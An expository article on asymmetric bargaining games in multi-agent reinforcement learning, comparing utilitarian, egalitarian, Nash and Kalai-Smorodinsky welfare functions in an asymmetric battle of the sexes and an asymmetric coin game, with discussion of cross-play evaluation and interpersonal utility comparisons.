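# Asymmetric bargaining games in multi-agent reinforcement learning: the conflict between utilitarian and egalitarian outcomes

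## Games with more than one way to cooperate

An asymmetric bargaining game is a game in which the players can cooperate in several efficient ways, disagree about which is best, and cannot even out their payoffs by swapping roles. In the versions studied here, the outcome with the largest total payoff gives one player much more than the other, and the outcome with equal payoffs has a smaller total. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, build such games to see which outcome the agents settle on and whether agents that learned separately can cooperate.

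In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, if no player could do better by changing only their own action. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. An equilibrium need not be Pareto-optimal, and much of game theory is about cases where it is not.

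### Three small games

Three two-player games with two actions per player show how bargaining differs from other kinds of cooperation. Each pair of numbers gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| Game | Both choose action 1 | Both choose action 2 | First chooses 1, second chooses 2 | First chooses 2, second chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
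| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| Battle of the sexes | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In a pure coordination game, the players want the same thing and only have to choose the same action. Neither player cares which action that is.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only difficulty is instead the temptation to defect. Action 1 is "cooperate" and action 2 is "defect", and defecting gives a player one point more whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So the only equilibrium is mutual defection at (1, 1), although both players would rather have (3, 3). It is clear what cooperating means, because mutual cooperation gives the largest total and equal shares.

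In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together. One prefers a Bach concert and the other prefers Stravinsky, so many papers call the game Bach or Stravinsky. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing. Going to either concert together is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, but the players prefer different ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of game a bargaining problem. Such a game has several Pareto-optimal equilibria, and the players disagree about which is best, but they all prefer any of them to failing to coordinate.

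Most experiments with learning agents use repeated games, in which the same players meet round after round and can react to what happened before. The discount factor sets how much a later payoff counts compared with an immediate one. The folk theorem states that if players care enough about the future, an equilibrium of the repeated game can sustain any attainable average payoffs that give each player at least what that player could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means the threat of future defection can sustain mutual cooperation. In the battle of the sexes, repetition mostly adds more equilibria. The players can go to Bach every time, go to Stravinsky every time, or alternate and average 2.5 each, and the theorem does not determine which of these they will pick.

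### A coin that both players can see

A two-player game is symmetric if, for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b), the pair (b, a) is also attainable. Otherwise, it is asymmetric. The battle of the sexes above is symmetric because (3, 2) and (2, 3) are both attainable.

Every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium that treats the players alike, but in a single round of the battle of the sexes, this equilibrium gives both players a low payoff. Each goes to their own favourite concert with probability 3/5, so they end up together with probability 12/25 and earn 1.2 each on average. If both went to one player's favourite instead, the other player would still earn 2.

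The players do much better if they both see the same fair coin land and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. They never miss each other, so their payoffs always total 5, the most the game offers, and each player averages 2.5. Neither has a reason to disobey the coin, because going to a different concert from the other player earns 0. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. If the players tossed private coins instead, they would miss each other half the time and average only 1.25 each.

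The coin also has a normative argument behind it. A welfare function is a rule that scores a joint outcome from all the players' payoffs, for instance by their sum or by the smallest of them. It is impartial if the score stays the same when the players swap payoffs. An impartial function must therefore score (3, 2) and (2, 3) equally, which leaves it no ground for favouring one concert over the other. The usual functions then have no objection to the coin:

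- the sum is 5 at either concert and 5 on average with the coin;
- the smallest payoff rises from 2 to 2.5;
- the product of the payoffs rises from 6 to 6.25.

Stastny and colleagues write that all impartial welfare functions recommend the fair coin. Strictly, that needs one more assumption. A function that counts only the larger payoff is also impartial, and it scores an outcome where one player gets 3 above one where both get 2.5. The claim holds for any function that never scores an even split below an uneven split of the same total, which includes the functions people actually defend.

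When an equilibrium has no mirror image, the choice between equilibria is sometimes easy. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with equilibria at (15, 10) and (1, 11). Swapping the payoffs in the second gives (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). So no impartial function that respects Pareto-optimality can prefer the second equilibrium, and a player who holds out for it is just being uncooperative. The choice is harder when reasonable impartial functions favor different outcomes, as they do when the two equilibria pay (4, 1) and (2, 2). Agents can then follow different defensible rules and clash, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement.

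### Agents that learn, and the partners they meet

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. When several learners share an environment, each one's reward depends on what the others do, and their behaviour keeps changing as they learn.

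When evaluating cooperation, it matters a great deal which trained policies are tested together. Suppose a researcher trains a pair of agents several times, each time from a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), and records the scores in a square table. Cell (i, j) holds the score when player one from run i meets player two from run j. The self-play score is the average of the diagonal cells, which pair agents that trained together. The cross-play score is the average of all the other cells, which pair agents from different runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that a large gap between the two averages means the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training run.

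*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) showed that agents can coordinate perfectly with their training partners and still fail with strangers, even when nobody's interests conflict. In its example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they pull the same one. If the levers are indistinguishable, they can only guess, and they match one time in ten. If one lever pays 0.9 instead, it is the only one both can recognise, so a sensible stranger pulls it, because guessing among the other nine earns about 0.11 on average. Agents trained by self-play did not do this. Each pair settled on its own arbitrary lever, so agents scored a full 1.0 with their training partners and failed entirely with agents from other runs.

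Runs from different seeds are a stand-in for agents from different developers. Wolski and colleagues tested whether they are a fair one in a cooperative game called Yokai, using eleven competent versions of one training method that differed in such things as network architecture and learning-rate schedule. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so these code-level differences hardly mattered.

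That is somewhat reassuring, but in Yokai both players share one reward. In a bargaining problem, two developers may also disagree about what a good outcome is, and training with a new random seed may not reproduce that disagreement. Stastny and colleagues therefore distinguish cross-play between agents trained towards the same idea of a good joint outcome from cross-play between agents trained towards different ones. When the players' rewards differ, each cell of the cross-play table also holds a pair of payoffs, and reducing the pair to one number requires a choice about how to weigh one player against the other.

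### From Schelling's house to the 2021 papers

The underlying problem long predates learning agents. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes the hypothetical sale of a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. Both sides would rather trade at any price within some range than walk away. But each side would also back down from any particular price in that range rather than lose the sale, and the other side knows it, so the logic of the situation does not single out a price.

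He wanted to know how a bargainer might still win, and his answer was commitment. If a buyer can visibly bind himself to pay no more than $16,000, the seller must accept that price or lose the sale. The tactic fails if the seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000. In one variation, the two negotiate by post, and an offer binds its sender once signed. If both sign before either letter arrives, both are "bound to incompatible positions" and there is no sale, although many prices would have suited them both.

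Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues applied this idea of commitment to machine learning in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft dated 8 March 2021. A developer who trains a policy and then releases it has in effect committed to some trade-off between its own interests and other people's. They quote a passage from Schelling about a buyer acting for a board of directors that has capped the price and will not meet again for months. Two letters that cross in the mail are arguably a closer parallel, because the developers release their policies at the same time and without communicating. Neither developer therefore gets the advantage of commitment, which depends on the other side seeing it before making its own.

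Research on learning agents had concentrated on games like the prisoner's dilemma. One influential example, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), studies cooperation over many steps instead of as a single choice. In its game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival from play. Not firing the beam counts as cooperating.

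To decide whether such a game is a social dilemma, they compare four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. Four conditions must hold:

1. R > P
2. R > S
3. 2R > T + S
4. T > R or P > S

The third condition, which is the one that matters for bargaining, is that two players who always cooperate earn more between them than two players who take turns exploiting each other. In the table above, the totals are 6 and 4. When the game is symmetric, as it is in this paper, the condition makes mutual cooperation the outcome to aim for by any ordinary standard, and the only remaining question is whether the agents will reach it.

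According to the March draft, this focus, along with the lack of cross-play evaluation, "obscures a fundamental problem". That seems right, and neither would have hidden the problem alone. Research on social dilemmas used games with conflicting interests but one obvious cooperative outcome, while cross-play research such as the lever experiment used games with many cooperative outcomes but no conflict. The problem would be visible only when agents from different runs played a game with both conflicting interests and many cooperative outcomes.

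Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had partly addressed these games. They cite a 2018 study by Cao and colleagues of negotiation between deep reinforcement learners, though it did not pair agents that had been trained independently. They also credit earlier writers who had found the prisoner's dilemma too narrow a model of cooperation, including Duncan Snidal in international relations and Ken Binmore in evolutionary game theory. A social dilemma can also have several incompatible ways of cooperating, but the standard test games did not have this feature.

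*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, the fuller version of the draft, appeared in November 2021 with more authors and replaced the term "mixed-motive coordination problems" with the plainer "bargaining problems". Stastny and colleagues presented it at two workshops of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper is best read as a starting point, because its agents were lookup tables and simple neural networks, every game had two players, and each player was assumed to know the other's rewards in full. Its main lasting contribution is its test, which uses games where a fair coin flip no longer satisfies everyone. Stastny and colleagues introduced two such games: an asymmetric battle of the sexes, which the March draft had already tried out, and an asymmetric version of the coin game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins.

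## The asymmetric battle of the sexes and its rival best outcomes

The asymmetric battle of the sexes keeps the two concerts of the ordinary game but changes the payoffs so that they no longer mirror each other. Stastny and colleagues use these numbers, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column plays B | Column plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

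The row player prefers B (Bach) and the column player prefers S (Stravinsky), but both would rather attend either concert together than go to different ones. Neither player gains from a mismatch, so the game has no counterpart to defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fails only when the players do not settle on the same concert. The choice is hard because B gives the larger total payoff, 5 against 4, while S gives both players equal payoffs.

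### The payoffs within reach

Suppose the players meet every round and choose B in a fraction p of the rounds. Row then averages 2 + 2p and column averages 2 − p. As p goes from 0 to 1, these averages trace a straight line from (2, 2) to (4, 1). Every point on the line is Pareto-optimal and satisfies V1 + 2V2 = 6, where V1 is row's average and V2 is column's. Column loses 1 point for every 2 that row gains, so increasing p raises the total and lowers the smaller payoff.

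The midpoint of the line is (3, 1.5). The players can reach it by tossing a coin that both can see or, in a repeated game, by alternating. When they alternate, discounting slightly favours the player whose concert comes first. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Stastny and colleagues used in their March draft, starting with B gives averages of about 3.02 and 1.49.

It is an equilibrium for both players always to play B, and another for both always to play S. In a third, much worse equilibrium, the players randomise independently. A player will randomise only if both actions give the same expected payoff. If column plays B with probability q, row expects 4q from B and 2(1 − q) from S, which are equal when q = 1/3. If row plays B with probability r, column expects r from B and 2(1 − r) from S, which are equal when r = 2/3. Each player therefore goes to their own favourite concert two times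 in three. They meet at B with probability 2/9, meet at S with probability 2/9, and miss each other with probability 5/9. Row averages 4/3 and column averages 2/3. Each would get more if they always met at the same concert, even the one that player likes less.

The payoffs 4/3 and 2/3 are also the most that each player can guarantee alone. Row can secure 4/3 against any opponent by playing B with probability 1/3. Every point on the line from (2, 2) to (4, 1) gives both players more than they can guarantee alone, so by the folk theorem sufficiently patient players can sustain any of these points, and a welfare function is needed to choose among them.

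### Four welfare functions and three answers

Three of the four functions below use the disagreement point (d1, d2), which Stastny and colleagues set at (0, 0), the payoffs from a mismatch.

| Welfare function | What it looks for | Outcome selected | How the players reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | largest V1 + V2 | (4, 1) | B every round |
| Egalitarian | largest value of the smaller of V1 − d1 and V2 − d2 | (2, 2) | S every round |
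| Nash | largest (V1 − d1) × (V2 − d2) | (3, 1.5) | alternation |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | gains in proportion to each player's best possible gain | (3, 1.5) | alternation |

All four answers follow from the formulas for the line. The total is 4 + p, which is largest at p = 1. The smaller payoff is the column player's, 2 − p, which is largest at p = 0. The product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p², which peaks at 4.5 when p = 1/2.

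*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives the Kalai-Smorodinsky function from a different set of axioms. The function starts from the most each player could get, which here is 4 for row and 2 for column. Row should then receive twice what column receives, so 2 + 2p = 2(2 − p), which again gives p = 1/2. Each player gets three quarters of their best possible payoff.

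These answers depend heavily on alternation. In a single round with no shared coin, the only efficient outcomes are (4, 1) at B and (2, 2) at S. The Nash product is 4 for both, so it favours neither. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function does not settle the choice either, because its answer depends on which player's payoff is the numerator. Stastny and colleagues write it as the gap between V1/V2 and the ratio of the best payoffs, 4/2, with a smaller gap being better. The gap is 2 at B and 1 at S, which favours S. Inverting both fractions changes the gaps to 0.25 and 0.5, which favours B. The formula gives a dependable answer only when some outcome makes the gap zero, as alternation does here.

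The egalitarian outcome depends on what the players earn if they fail to agree. Suppose that instead of earning nothing, they fall back to the equilibrium where they randomise separately, which pays 4/3 to row and 2/3 to column. The utilitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky outcomes do not change. However, equal gains over the new disagreement point require p = 2/9, which pays about 2.44 to row and 1.78 to column. So (2, 2) is the egalitarian outcome only if row would earn no more than column without an agreement.

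In their experiments, Stastny and colleagues used the utilitarian function and an inequity-averse function. The inequity-averse function subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards and also favours (2, 2) when the penalty is large enough.

### What the axioms demand

Bargaining theorists usually defend a rule by its general properties, which they call axioms. An axiom can describe how real negotiators behave or state what a fair arbitrator should do, as Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains, and an axiom that suits one negotiation may not suit another. Stastny and colleagues compare the four functions on five properties. Their comparison looks like this, with two entries qualified for reasons given below:

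| Property | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Impartiality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence of units | no | no | yes | yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Resource monotonicity | no | with a condition | no | only a weaker form |

Efficiency requires a Pareto-optimal outcome, which in this game means a point on the line from (2, 2) to (4, 1). Impartiality makes (4, 1) and (1, 4) equally good, but (1, 4) is not attainable here, so impartiality does not settle the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2).

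Together, though, efficiency and impartiality can eliminate some equilibria. They ruled out (1, 11) in the earlier example because its mirror image, (11, 1), is worse for both players than (15, 10). Economists call this comparison the Suppes-Sen principle, after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. One outcome beats another if it is better for everyone, either as it stands or after the players trade places. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, quotes Sen's view that the principle captures what is most appealing in both the utilitarian and the maximin (worst-off-first) approaches. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, the principle eliminates nothing on the line. Swapping (4, 1) gives (1, 4), which is worse than (2, 2) for one player and better for the other.

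The elimination is also weaker when players can take turns. In the game with (15, 10) and (1, 11), the utilitarian and Nash functions select (15, 10) every round. The egalitarian function, which maximizes the smaller payoff, selects (15, 10) in two rounds out of three and (1, 11) in the third. Each player then averages about 10.33 per round, and the total falls from 25 to about 20.67. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function selects (1, 11) in roughly 9% of rounds. A column player has an egalitarian argument for (1, 11) every third round, but no impartial argument for insisting on it every round.

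The Kalai-Smorodinsky function can even violate the Suppes-Sen principle. Mariotti gives an example where it selects roughly (0.78, 0.69) although (0.725, 0.8) is attainable. Swapping the players turns the latter into (0.8, 0.725), which is higher in both positions than the selected outcome. The function is impartial between the players' names, but it also depends on each player's best possible payoff, which can differ between them.

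Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing outcomes that the players would not choose should not change their choice. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, defended it by saying that two people who accept a bargain as fair should also be willing to agree not to look for bargains outside a smaller set that contains it. If the Bach hall opens only every other night, p cannot exceed 1/2, but alternation is still possible and the Nash product still selects it. Row's best possible payoff falls from 4 to 3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky function now requires V1/V2 = 3/2 and moves to about (2.57, 1.71). Row is worse off because the players lost Bach nights that they would not have used. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether an option that a player gives up should count in a fair settlement. Kıbrıs notes that critics have long disputed the word "irrelevant" and that this dispute motivated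 the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

Resource monotonicity requires that nobody lose when some payoff rises. Suppose meeting at B pays (6, 1) instead of (4, 1). The Nash product is then highest at (5, 1.25), so raising row's payoff at B lowers column's payoff from 1.5 to 1.25. Maximizing the utilitarian function can also lower row's payoff when column's rises. If B pays (4, 1) but meeting at S pays (2, 4) instead of (2, 2), the highest total moves from B to S and row's payoff drops from 4 to 2.

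Stastny and colleagues say the Kalai-Smorodinsky function satisfies resource monotonicity, but it also fails the property as they word it. When the payoffs at B are (6, 1), the function selects about (4.29, 1.43), and the column player is again worse off. It does satisfy a narrower condition, that the column player cannot become worse off if their opportunities improve at every level of the row player's payoff and the row player's best possible payoff stays the same.

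The egalitarian function keeps column at 2 when B improves to (6, 1), but it is also monotonic only under a condition. In the game with (15, 10), suppose the second equilibrium initially pays (1, 9), so the egalitarian outcome is (15, 10). If (1, 9) rises to (1, 11), the egalitarian outcome becomes the equal split at 10.33, and row loses almost 5 points. This cannot happen in the usual theoretical setting, where players can always discard payoff and the rule selects only the largest equal gains. There, the outcome before the rise is (10, 10), so both players benefit. However, (10, 10) wastes 5 points that row could have had without reducing column's payoff.

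### The same game in different units

The conflict between (4, 1) and (2, 2) depends on the units in which each player's payoffs are measured. Doubling row's payoffs in an ordinary battle of the sexes, with payoffs (2, 1) at B and (1, 2) at S, produces the asymmetric game. Halving them instead gives (1, 1) at B and (0.5, 2) at S.

| Row's payoffs | Both at B | Both at S | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky |
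|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1, 1 | 0.5, 2 | always S | always B | alternate |
| Unchanged | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | any mixture | alternate | alternate |
| Doubled | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | always B | always S | alternate |

With row's payoffs halved, S has the larger total (2.5 against 2) and B has the equal split, so the utilitarian and egalitarian answers have swapped. The players' preferences have not changed, since row still likes B twice as much as S and column still likes S twice as much as B. The equilibrium in which the players randomise separately is also the same in all three versions, with each player choosing their own favourite two times in three. Only the size of row's payoffs relative to column's differs, which does not affect any decision either player makes for their own benefit. It can affect a learning algorithm, whose updates may depend on the size of the rewards.

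As row's payoffs are scaled up, the egalitarian outcome changes gradually, while the utilitarian outcome changes abruptly. Suppose we multiply row's payoffs in the ordinary game by k, and let p be the share of rounds at B. The total payoff is k + 2 + p(k − 1), so the utilitarian outcome switches from S to B as k passes 1. The two players' payoffs are equal when p = (2 − k)/(1 + k), so the egalitarian share of rounds at B falls from 1 at k = 1/2 to 0 at k = 2, which is the asymmetric game. At k = 1.5, the egalitarian outcome still includes B in one round out of five.

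This also explains why the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions agree here. The ordinary game is symmetric, so any efficient and impartial rule that selects a single outcome must select (1.5, 1.5). If the rule is also independent of units, doubling row's payoffs must double row's share and change nothing else, which gives (3, 1.5). The two functions differ on independence of irrelevant alternatives and resource monotonicity, but these properties matter only in games that cannot be made symmetric by rescaling a player's payoffs. Rescaling works exactly when the ratio of the better payoff to the worse one is the same for both players. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, both ratios are 2. With (6, 1) at B, row's ratio is 3, and the two functions select different outcomes, as they did above.

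For people who accept independence of units, this game is therefore barely more controversial than the symmetric one, and they should alternate. The conflict exists only for people who think 2 points for row are worth the same as 2 points for column.

### Comparing one player's gains with another's

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a split at the core of bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions rest on the view that utilities can't be meaningfully compared between people, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions rest on the view that they can, for example as the amount each person would be willing to pay.

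Nash's argument starts with how to measure one person's preferences. Someone who chooses consistently among gambles behaves as if maximising the average of some numerical utility. But if a function u describes those choices, so does au + b for any positive a. Setting the utility of failed cooperation to zero fixes b, but each bargainer's a can still be any positive number. A bargaining rule whose outcome changed with a would depend on something that no choice could reveal. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union negotiating a tariff with a country that wants to join. Doubling the Union's payoff at every tariff doubles its payoff under the Nash rule but leaves the agreed tariff at one half.

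Nash wanted to work out what each bargainer should expect to get, not to argue that the product is fair or that comparisons between people are meaningless. He assumed that both bargainers were highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. His symmetry axiom expresses the equal skill. For players who differ in bargaining power, Kıbrıs gives a weighted version of the product, in which each player's gain has an exponent reflecting that player's power. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, the weighted product selects B every round if the row player has two thirds of the bargaining power, and S every round if the row player has one third. The Nash approach can therefore justify either extreme, but only by appeal to bargaining power. In support of the even case, the March draft cites a result that very patient players who take turns making offers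 arrive at the Nash outcome.

Nash also considered bargainers who share a common scale, money. If each person's utility is roughly proportional to money over the relevant range, and they can pay each other, both make the same money profit under his rule. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, the players would go to B every round, collect 5 between them, and row would pay column 1.5, leaving each with 2.5. This outcome would have both the largest total and an equal split, so the conflict also depends on the players being unable to pay each other.

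A rule that doesn't compare the players' utilities also has drawbacks. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the candidate country's payoff rises with the tariff. If the candidate becomes more averse to risk while the Union does not, the Nash tariff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The candidate's greater risk aversion hardly seems like a reason to give it less.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparing different people's utilities. He imagines having a ticket to a Mozart concert that he cannot use and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. People constantly make such judgements, in private life and when deciding whom a government should help. He grants that we have only indirect evidence about other people's minds. But he argues that differences between people's utilities have causes, such as genes, education and experience, and that the same psychological laws connect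 those causes to utility in everyone. A comparison is then a meaningful estimate based on those laws, though it can be wrong, especially across cultures. Harsanyi accepts that some comparisons may be impossible, such as judging how much pleasure other people really get from an esoteric form of abstract art.

He also distinguishes comparing differences in utility from comparing levels. Adding utilities requires comparing differences, such as row's gain of 2 from moving to B and column's loss of 1, so the zero point of each scale does not matter. The maximin principle, which John Rawls made famous, requires comparing levels to establish who is worse off. The egalitarian function in the table above differs slightly from Rawls's principle because it subtracts the disagreement point and therefore compares gains.

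Harsanyi then shows that anyone who compares utility levels between people, and who thinks the size of utility differences is meaningful within each person, must also accept comparisons of differences between people. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, suppose row and column are equally badly off after a mismatch and equally well off at S. Moving from a mismatch to S is then the same gain for both, which gives them a common unit. In that unit, row gains twice as much from moving to B as column loses. A defender of (2, 2) who relies on comparing levels therefore cannot object to the utilitarian's arithmetic, and must instead make the moral claim that a loss to the worse-off player matters more than a larger gain to the better-off one.

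Harsanyi also proved a theorem in 1955 that derives a utilitarian rule from assumptions about rational choice, but it does not settle the question of units. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the theorem shows that moral evaluation must follow totals of the numbers assigned to individuals, and the standard objection is to ask what those numbers mean. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that the original theorem allowed some people's utilities to count for more than others'. In this game, the theorem is compatible with three different rankings, depending on the weights. If row's payoffs get a weight of w and column's a weight of 1, the weighted total favours B when w is above 1/2 and S when it is below. A weight of exactly 1/2 undoes the doubling that created the asymmetric game, which makes every point on the line equally good.

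Ehud Kalai's work gives a different reason to compare utilities between players. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the egalitarian idea to larger groups, on the principle that people who cooperate should receive equal compensation for it, measured in utility that is comparable between them. "Monotonic" here means that no player loses when the available outcomes improve. When B improved to (6, 1), both rules that ignore units reduced column's payoff. The egalitarian rule did not, because it compares column's gain directly with row's instead of adjusting to row's new prospects.

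In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) try to use less information by rescaling each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding. They derive this method from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for turning individual preferences into a social choice. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, dividing row's payoffs by 4 and column's by 2 makes the payoffs (1, 0.5) at B and (0.5, 1) at S. The total is then 1.5 everywhere on the line between them, so the utilitarian preference for B disappears. Maximizing the smaller payoff on this scale gives 0.75 each, which again means alternating between B and S. The method still compares utilities between people, but by a convention that treats the best outcome for one person as worth the same as the best outcome for another. Dhillon and Mertens openly accept that it also gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

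Mariotti takes a middle position. He thinks that comparisons are meaningful but that an arbitrator will rarely have the facts to make them. The arbitrator should therefore choose an outcome that satisfies the Suppes-Sen principle whatever the true scale turns out to be. Suppose row's payoffs are worth three quarters of the printed numbers, so that B pays (3, 1) and S pays (1.5, 2). Playing S every round then violates the principle, because playing B in two rounds out of five would pay (2.1, 1.6). With the players swapped, that is (1.6, 2.1), which is higher in both places than (1.5, 2). If row's payoffs are worth only three tenths of the printed numbers, playing B every round fails in the same way. Alternation satisfies the principle at every scale. Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only unit-independent rule with this guarantee.

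That is a good argument for alternation when nobody knows how the payoffs compare. It is weaker for people who know, or think they know, which is roughly the position of two developers who each choose how to score a joint outcome. Stastny and colleagues assume that each player knows the other's rewards in full, but players can know these numbers and still lack a common scale for comparing them. Two developers could therefore clash even if they chose the same welfare function. If both train for the largest total, but one uses the payoffs as printed and the other first divides the row player's by four, the first trains an agent to go to B and the second trains one to go to S, so both agents get 0 when they meet.

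## The asymmetric coin game

Agents in the coin game walk across a board, and their intentions become clear only after several moves, whereas players in the battle of the sexes cooperate or fail to cooperate in a single choice. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) proposed the original game, a prisoner's dilemma spread over many steps. The asymmetric version adds a dispute over how to share the gains from cooperation.

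### The original game

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these rules:

1. Two agents, Red and Blue, move around a small grid that holds one coin, either red or blue.
2. An agent that steps onto the coin takes it and earns 1 point, whatever the coin's colour.
3. If the coin was of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points.
4. A new coin of random colour then appears on a random cell.

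Details vary between versions. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a five-by-five board and games that lasted 500 steps on average. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses a three-by-three board whose edges wrap around, with one coin of each colour always present. In this version, if both agents reach the same coin at the same time, each earns 1 and the coin's owner also loses 2. *VS-Bench* (2025) uses the game to test models that read the board from an image.

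An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The total therefore rises by 1 when an agent takes its own coin and falls by 1 when it takes the other's. If two equally quick agents chase every coin, each averages zero per coin, because four cases are equally likely: it takes its own coin (+1), it takes the other's coin (+1), it loses its own coin to the other agent (−2), or the other agent takes its own coin (0).

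If a greedy agent meets one that takes only its own colour, the greedy agent gets all of its own coins and about half of the other's. The average points per coin, with Red's first, are then:

| | Blue takes only blue coins | Blue chases every coin |
|---|---|---|
| Red takes only red coins | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.75 |
| Red chases every coin | 0.75, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) derives the same averages of 0.5 and 0 for two agents that behave alike, but gives 1.5 for a lone greedy agent. An average of 1.5 is impossible because each step offers only one coin, worth 1 point. The corrected average of 0.75 still exceeds 0.5, so an agent gains by being greedy when the other cooperates, and the payoff table meets all four conditions that Leibo and colleagues set for a social dilemma.

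The total payoff is largest, and the shares are equal, when each player takes only coins of their own colour. Other patterns are also Pareto-efficient. For example, Red could take all the red coins and every fifth blue one, which would average 0.6 for Red and 0.2 for Blue. Both would still do better than if they each took coins of either colour. But the total would fall from 1 to 0.8 and the shares would be unequal, so this pattern is worse by the sum of the payoffs, the smaller payoff and the product. Stastny and colleagues accordingly describe the original game as having a single cooperative payoff profile.

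### A coin that takes two agents

In the asymmetric bargaining coin game, Stastny and colleagues replace the ordinary coins with two new kinds. The agents can take a cooperation coin only together, and it gives one of them a larger reward than the other. An agent takes a disagreement coin alone, and only if the coin matches its colour. The total reward is largest if the agents always take the cooperation coin. For a more equal result, the agent that gets less from cooperation coins must sometimes take a disagreement coin, and the other agent must not punish it for doing so.

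There are other ways to make a coin game unequal. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), for example, coins of one colour appear fifteen times as often as coins of the other.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Stastny and colleagues. Suppose a cooperation coin gives Red a reward of 7 and Blue a reward of 5, while a disagreement coin gives its owner 8 and the other agent nothing. The board always holds one cooperation coin and one disagreement coin, which is equally likely to be red or blue. Taking either coin replaces both. For now, every pickup takes the same time.

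An agent can either join the other for every cooperation coin or grab every disagreement coin of its own colour. The averages per pickup are:

| | Blue always joins | Blue grabs every blue disagreement coin |
|---|---|---|
| Red always joins | 7, 5 | 3.5, 6.5 |
| Red grabs every red disagreement coin | 7.5, 2.5 | 4, 4 |

Each agent does better by grabbing, regardless of what the other does, but both end up worse off if both grab. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, although mutual cooperation gives the agents unequal payoffs. Stastny and colleagues likewise class their coin game as both a social dilemma and an asymmetric bargaining problem, whereas their battle of the sexes is only a bargaining problem.

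### Ten pickups, four welfare functions

Suppose the agents make ten pickups, five of them with a blue disagreement coin on the board. Red always goes for the cooperation coin, and Blue goes for the disagreement coin alone some number of times.

| Blue's solo coins | Red's total | Blue's total | Sum | Smaller total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 | 120 | 50 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 63 | 53 | 116 | 53 | 3,339 |
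| 2 | 56 | 56 | 112 | 56 | 3,136 |
| 3 | 49 | 59 | 108 | 49 | 2,891 |

The utilitarian function selects no solo coins and the egalitarian function selects two. An evenly spaced egalitarian sequence would be four cooperation coins, a solo coin for Blue, four more cooperation coins and another solo coin. All four rows are Pareto-optimal because each solo coin raises Blue's total by 3 and lowers Red's by 7.

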